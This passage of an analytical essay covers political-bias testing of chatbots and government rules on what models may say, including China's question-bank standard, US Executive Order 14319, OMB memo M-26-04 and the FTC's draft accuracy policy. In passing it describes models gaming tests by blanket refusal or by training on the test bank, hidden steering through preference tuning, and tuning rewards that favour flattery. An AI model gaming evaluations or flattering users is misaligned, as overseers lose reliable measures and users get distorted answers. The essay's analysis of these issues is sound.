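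Without a test, developers would have to rely on complaints, which mostly come from people who already care about politics. A published test also gives critics something specific to challenge. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so others can check whether the mirrored requests match. But developers can train on public prompts, so outsiders should also write new questions and keep them private until they have tested the models.

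Several measures together are harder to game than one. Vague answers may pass a test of equal treatment but fail a test of helpfulness, and checking factual claims against an answer key should reveal false balance. A developer can still go wrong by adding the scores together and training a model to maximize the total. Santurkar and colleagues offered their poll comparison as a way to understand models and warned against blindly optimizing it. Developers can follow that advice by keeping some political tests out of training and investigating a bad result before they change the reward.

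Companies still have to decide which questions have factual answers and which call for balance. Anthropic's guidance tells Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but people disagree about where consensus exists. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with civil society groups from across the political spectrum, and Anthropic has brought in outside organizations to review how its models handle political conversations. The companies make the final decision, though US federal neutrality rules now give them a reason to consider the government's view.

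## Government criteria for what models may say

A company can ignore a critic's definition of neutrality, but a government can enforce its own through registration rules, lawsuits and the loss of contracts. Governments have ordinary reasons to set standards for chatbots, since bad medical advice harms people whatever their politics. But some official criteria pass or fail a model based on the political position its answers take. The same document can contain both kinds of requirement, so each needs to be judged separately.

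### How to recognize a political test

The most useful check for political bias in a rule is to reverse an answer's political position, keep its evidence and usefulness the same, and see whether its score changes. Under a rule that every statistic needs a source, equally good essays for and against higher taxes get the same score. A rule against undermining confidence in the ruling party penalizes criticism but not praise, however good the writing. Because the comparison requires equal evidence, a rule against false claims about vaccines doesn't count as political merely because one party makes more of them.

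Many official criteria are too vague for this check alone to be enough. It also helps to ask whether the officials' opponents would reach the same verdict from the same answer and evidence. If they wouldn't, the verdict depends on who judges. That is more worrying when officials judge answers about themselves or their allies, and when no court can overrule them. Officials can also enforce neutrally worded criteria one-sidedly, so it helps to look at which cases they pursue.

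### China's question banks

The Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require chatbots offered to the public in mainland China to adhere to "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. This test is political, since an essay in favor of ending one-party rule risks breaking the rules while an equally careful essay in favor of keeping it does not.

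The final rules were milder than an April draft. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, the draft would have required a government safety review of every model and threatened fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The final version required reviews only for services open to the public. It also asked companies to take effective measures toward the government's goals, but did not require them to meet those goals in every case.

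Companies then needed a way to show that their measures worked. China's cybersecurity standards committee published requirements for the security assessment in March 2024, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The document, which Georgetown University's research center CSET translated into English, calls for banks of test questions covering 31 risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a bank of forbidden requests and no more than 5% of the questions in another bank, which includes questions about China's political system and history.

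Together, these limits prevent a model from gaming the test by refusing everything to do with politics. Such a model would do well on the forbidden requests but fail on the ordinary questions. To pass, a model has to discuss Chinese history in an acceptable way.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it, as did several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. A compliance guide by Tech Jacks Solutions gives the standard's minimums as 2,000 test questions and 10,000 filter keywords, and lists the standard as recommended, not mandatory. But officials use it when they register services that can shape public opinion, so companies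 have a strong reason to follow it.

At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. If the questions were spread evenly over the risks, a model could fail every question on three of them and still score just over 90%.

### Training on the government's test

The standard also covers the steps before testing. Providers must sample each data source before and after collecting from it, and they may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". That label mainly covers 29 of the 31 risks. An archive of accurate reporting could therefore fail if enough of it dealt with forbidden subjects.

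The standard requires stricter checks on raters' safety labels, including political ones, than on labels that teach ordinary skills. At least one reviewer must approve each safety label, while for ordinary labels the provider only has to check a sample from each batch. If the sample contains mistakes, the provider redoes the batch. If it contains illegal content, the provider has to throw the batch away.

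Such labels can change a model's answers without any visible refusal, so the user gets a fluent answer with no hint that anything is missing. Suppose half of a base model's answers about a protest criticize the authorities, and raters prefer the uncritical answer in 95% of comparisons between the two kinds. Tuning at an optimization strength of β = 1 reduces the share of critical answers to 5%, and β = 2 reduces it to about 0.3%.

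The standard suggests using the question bank to optimize the model and then testing it again, so the test is no longer an independent check. A provider could meet the 90% requirement with a model that handles the listed questions well but fails when a user words them differently.

Much of the standard has nothing to do with politics. Providers need people's consent before training on their personal information, and they must work to make answers more accurate and useful. But the accuracy clause calls for answers that fit "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Scientists anywhere can check the scientific part, but what counts as mainstream depends on who describes it. CSET, which also translated this standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter measures, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies and the speed at which they release new models.

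### What the US government will buy

The United States first set criteria for the models its own government buys. In Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Trump (2025) wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate private AI models but must not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two principles.

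The "truth-seeking" criterion requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" criterion requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

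Truth-seeking, as written, is a quality standard that many critics of Trump's order would accept. Neutrality is harder to classify because the general rule covers every ideology, but the order names only DEI and no comparable concept from the right. Its definition of DEI includes both the distortion of facts about race or sex and the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that fairly summarized the research on unconscious bias could fall under that definition.

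Trump's three examples of bad model behavior are also different kinds of failure. One model drew popes and Vikings with the wrong race or sex, an error that people of any party can recognize. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races, which testers could catch by making the same request about each race. The last model wouldn't approve of misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, which is a bad moral judgment by most standards but not a factual mistake.

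The order also leaves unclear how to treat a political lean that developers didn't intend. Fulay and colleagues found that training reward models only on true and false statements usually made them lean left. No developer in that experiment intentionally encoded a partisan judgment, so such a lean wouldn't violate the order's sentence about developers, but an official could still decide that the resulting model isn't neutral.

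Disclosure gives vendors some protection. They can be open about ideological judgments by showing the government a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and the order directs officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. But if an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke its terms and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the vendor pays for taking the model out of service.

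That penalty could lead vendors to tilt a balanced model to one side if they expect one-sided enforcement, even when the rule's text is even-handed and nobody orders the change. Suppose removal would cost a vendor $10 million, and the vendor estimates a 5% chance that officials will object to a left lean and a 0.5% chance that they will object to a right lean. Its expected cost is $550,000. If moving the model slightly to the right halves the first risk and doubles the second, the expected cost falls to $350,000.

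### Documents instead of a pass mark

The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), memo M-26-04, told agencies to put the two principles into new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones. The memo repeats the neutrality principle but drops the words "such as DEI". It does not set a list of questions or a passing score.

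Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, guides for users and a way to report bad answers. If they need more, they can ask about:

- training, including steps that affect how factual the answers are
- system prompts and content filters
- the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics
- changes that companies further down the supply chain have made
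- changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government

The last item would reveal adjustments made to comply with China's content standard or a US state's discrimination law. The list omits adjustments made to please the federal government, although a buyer who wants a neutral model has just as much reason to know about them.

Vought gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their policies and set up a way for staff to report answers that violate the principles. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. It doesn't apply to national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to follow it for those systems as well. Agencies can adapt it to the task. For a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, for example, the memo says truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality.

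Asking for documents makes sense in some ways. A system prompt that tells a model to distrust the media is easy to spot, and different agencies can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. But documents reveal less about preference tuning, because a judge model can apply a constitution in ways its text doesn't show, as Gaebler and colleagues found. Vendors also supply the bias tests and may have trained their models to pass them.

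By the criteria above, the memo is closer to a quality standard than the order it implements is, since any buyer might want to know how a supplier tested its product. Agencies could still use the memo as a political test by ending contracts over answers that offended officials, and such decisions would be harder to dispute because it sets no passing score.

### Missouri's complaint about a ranking

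Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, had already written to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta in July 2025 to object to chatbots that ranked Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and asked for records of how they shape their chatbots' answers.

There is no agreed measure of a president's record on antisemitism, so a chatbot that ranks presidents on it should explain its criteria or say that the order depends on them. It would be reasonable to criticize a ranking that does neither, even one with Trump at the top. But Bailey objected to Trump's place in the list, and it is hard to imagine him sending the same letters if the chatbots had put Trump first.

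The letters therefore look like a political test, even though the law behind them is neutral. They had limited direct force, since a letter isn't a judgment and the companies could have defended themselves in court. But a company might still find it easier to change its model's answer than to hand over internal records.

### The Federal Trade Commission's deception theory

A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal government's main consumer protection agency, developed a broader version of the same idea. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions.

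On July 1, 2026, FTC (2026) commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. Its argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies advertise their products as accurate. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the draft cites claims by Anthropic and OpenAI and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
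2. Users therefore reasonably expect a chatbot to try to give the best answer it can.
3. If a company secretly steers answers toward some other goal, it may be deceiving those users.
4. The company can avoid this by telling users about the other goal, clearly enough to change what they expect.

Under the FTC's draft policy statement on AI accuracy, honest mistakes don't count as deception. Neither does blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the draft's main example of deception, a company that secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts.

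The theory could also apply to companies that give in to officials. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) lists changes made under political or public pressure among the conduct that worries the FTC. If Google had quietly moved Trump up its ranking after Bailey's letter, that change might have been deceptive. It might also be deceptive for a vendor to quietly move its public chatbot to the right to protect a federal contract.

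The Federal Register published the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* as a proposal on July 7, 2026, and comments closed on July 31. The FTC doesn't appear to have issued a final version. Even a final statement would create no new legal duties; it would set out how the FTC interprets a law that already binds companies.

### What the theory means for preference tuning

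Preference tuning steers every answer, so the FTC would have to decide which steering counts as deception. It can't use the untuned model as its standard of accuracy, because that model repeats the misconceptions in its training text. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) similarly argues that the draft rests on a misunderstanding of how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

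Rewards also usually combine several goals. Suppose accuracy gives a true answer 1 point more than a false one, while a second goal gives the false answer 1 point more and has weight w. The true answer then leads by 1 − w. If the base policy gives both answers equally often and β = 5, the share of false answers depends on w:

| Weight of the second goal (w) | False answers after tuning |
|---|---|
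| 0 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 92% |

According to a footnote in the draft, which Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) quote in full in *Comments of TechFreedom*, the exact line may be difficult to draw, but a company crosses it if it forces a system to "prioritize a singular ideological objective over all else". That describes a very large w. But even at w = 0.5, where accuracy counts for twice as much as the other goal, false answers are about eleven times as common as they would be without that goal. PPC Land notes that the draft doesn't define where routine safety tuning ends and ideological steering begins.

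Intent is another problem, because biases such as the one toward long answers can develop without anyone choosing them. The draft targets deliberate design choices, so it probably doesn't cover these biases. But a company has a weaker argument that the draft doesn't apply if it measures the bias, keeps training on the same reward and continues to advertise accuracy.

The theory might work best on flattery, which isn't an ideological problem. In the draft, the FTC treats a company's motive as irrelevant, whether profit, influence over public opinion or anything else. A company that promises accurate advice but knowingly rewards flattery because it brings users back fits the theory at least as well as one with a political agenda. Users would have good reason to want to know about this, and people on both sides of politics could agree on the evidence.

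Disclosing a model's training goals is difficult. The FTC would not accept a line in the terms of service, and the further a model departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be. A full list of goals could also be very long, since even one constitution can produce hundreds of rubric items. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) suggests that companies consider whether their internal records identify competing goals and whether their public claims about accuracy match what they train models to optimize. These checks are useful whatever happens to the FTC's proposal.

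### When a state law changes the answer

The proposal is also part of a dispute over who may regulate AI. In December 2025, Trump ordered the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The proposal names Colorado's law on AI discrimination. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the FTC argues that steering a model to comply with such a law may still deceive consumers.

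Colorado had already rewritten the law. PPC Land reports that xAI sued over the original version in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the case, and a court temporarily blocked enforcement. The legislature then passed a replacement, which takes effect in January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC thinks the new version raises many of the same concerns. No court has ruled on whether Section 5 overrides it. EPIC disputes that obeying a state AI law is deceptive in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026).

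The FTC assumes that preventing discrimination makes a model less accurate. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* calls this false and contrary to more than a decade of research. Either side can be right, depending on why a model treats two groups differently. Suppose a lending model predicts that 90% of one group and 80% of another will repay their loans. If both groups repay 90% of the time and the model had poor data on the second group, correcting the gap makes the model more accurate. If the true rates are 90% and 80%, forcing both predictions to 85% makes it less accurate. Only repayment data can show which case applies, and generally presuming that corrections for bias are ideological would be a mistake in the first case.

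### Who would judge accuracy

Supporters of the US measures have a strong case on disclosure. Someone who asks a chatbot about a loan or an illness can't inspect its reward, and few people check its answers. The draft cites a figure that over 90% do no further fact-checking, though the figure comes from a Forbes column about Anthropic's research. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for financial, legal and medical help. A government agency is also a customer and is entitled to ask for a truthful product. A disclosure rule also leaves developers free to build an opinionated chatbot, as long as they are open about it.

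Sayyed (2026) adds that AI has never been exempt from Section 5. The FTC has already acted against companies over claims about what their AI could do, including DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", and Evolv Technologies. Officials can compare specific claims like these with the product's performance. The FTC could likewise check the claim "our model rarely invents sources" without taking a political position.

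The main objection to the draft is that when a company claims its model is objective, officials would have to decide what objectivity means. Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC can't police claims of accuracy without deciding what is accurate. They recall that in 2004 activists asked the agency to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". The chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because he saw no way to evaluate the petition without evaluating the news. They also cite a 2024 Supreme Court decision about social media, in which the court wrote that it is "no job for government" to decide the right balance of private expression.

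They accept that a chatbot paid to recommend a product may be deceptive if it hides the payment, and that some health claims could be too. It is less certain than they suggest that courts would protect a chatbot's ordinary answers as fully as a newspaper's, but the difficulty Muris described would remain even if the law allowed the FTC to go ahead.

Critics with very different politics share this worry, though many of them disagree about how much the government should regulate AI companies in general. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all digital rights groups, fear that the FTC would become the arbiter of accuracy (*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier*, 2026). Free-market groups agree with the FTC about state laws but not about its own role. The R Street Institute wants federal action against a patchwork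 of state AI rules but also warns against "algorithmic speech policing" (*R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, 2026). The libertarian Cato Institute thinks the draft correctly identifies free speech problems in state laws and urges the FTC to be just as careful about its own power.

The evidence of harm is also thin. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) complains that the agency identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer, and BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) finds that nearly all of the draft's examples are hypothetical. An agency can reasonably warn companies before anyone is harmed, but real cases would have shown which practices it intends to treat as deceptive.

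The central rule's wording passes the test of reversing the political position, since it covers hidden steering in any direction. The rule does worse on the test of whether political opponents would reach the same verdict. Officials of both parties could agree on whether a chatbot gave the wrong unemployment rate, but not on whether an account of slavery's effects on the present is accurate history or an ideological correction. The policy's context is also less neutral than its wording, because the draft's leading example and the law it names both concern left-wing causes, and the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, presented the policy as a way to advance one of Trump's goals. Consumer Federation of America (2026) wants the whole statement withdrawn, partly because it aligns the agency with a political agenda.

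A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. The FTC could police only claims that evidence can prove false and hidden goals that appear in a company's own records, such as payments from advertisers or a reward for keeping users online. It could apply the same standard to instructions like those xAI gave its raters about "woke ideology". If xAI disclosed such instructions clearly, users could decide whether they wanted that chatbot, and the FTC would not have to rule on which answers were woke.
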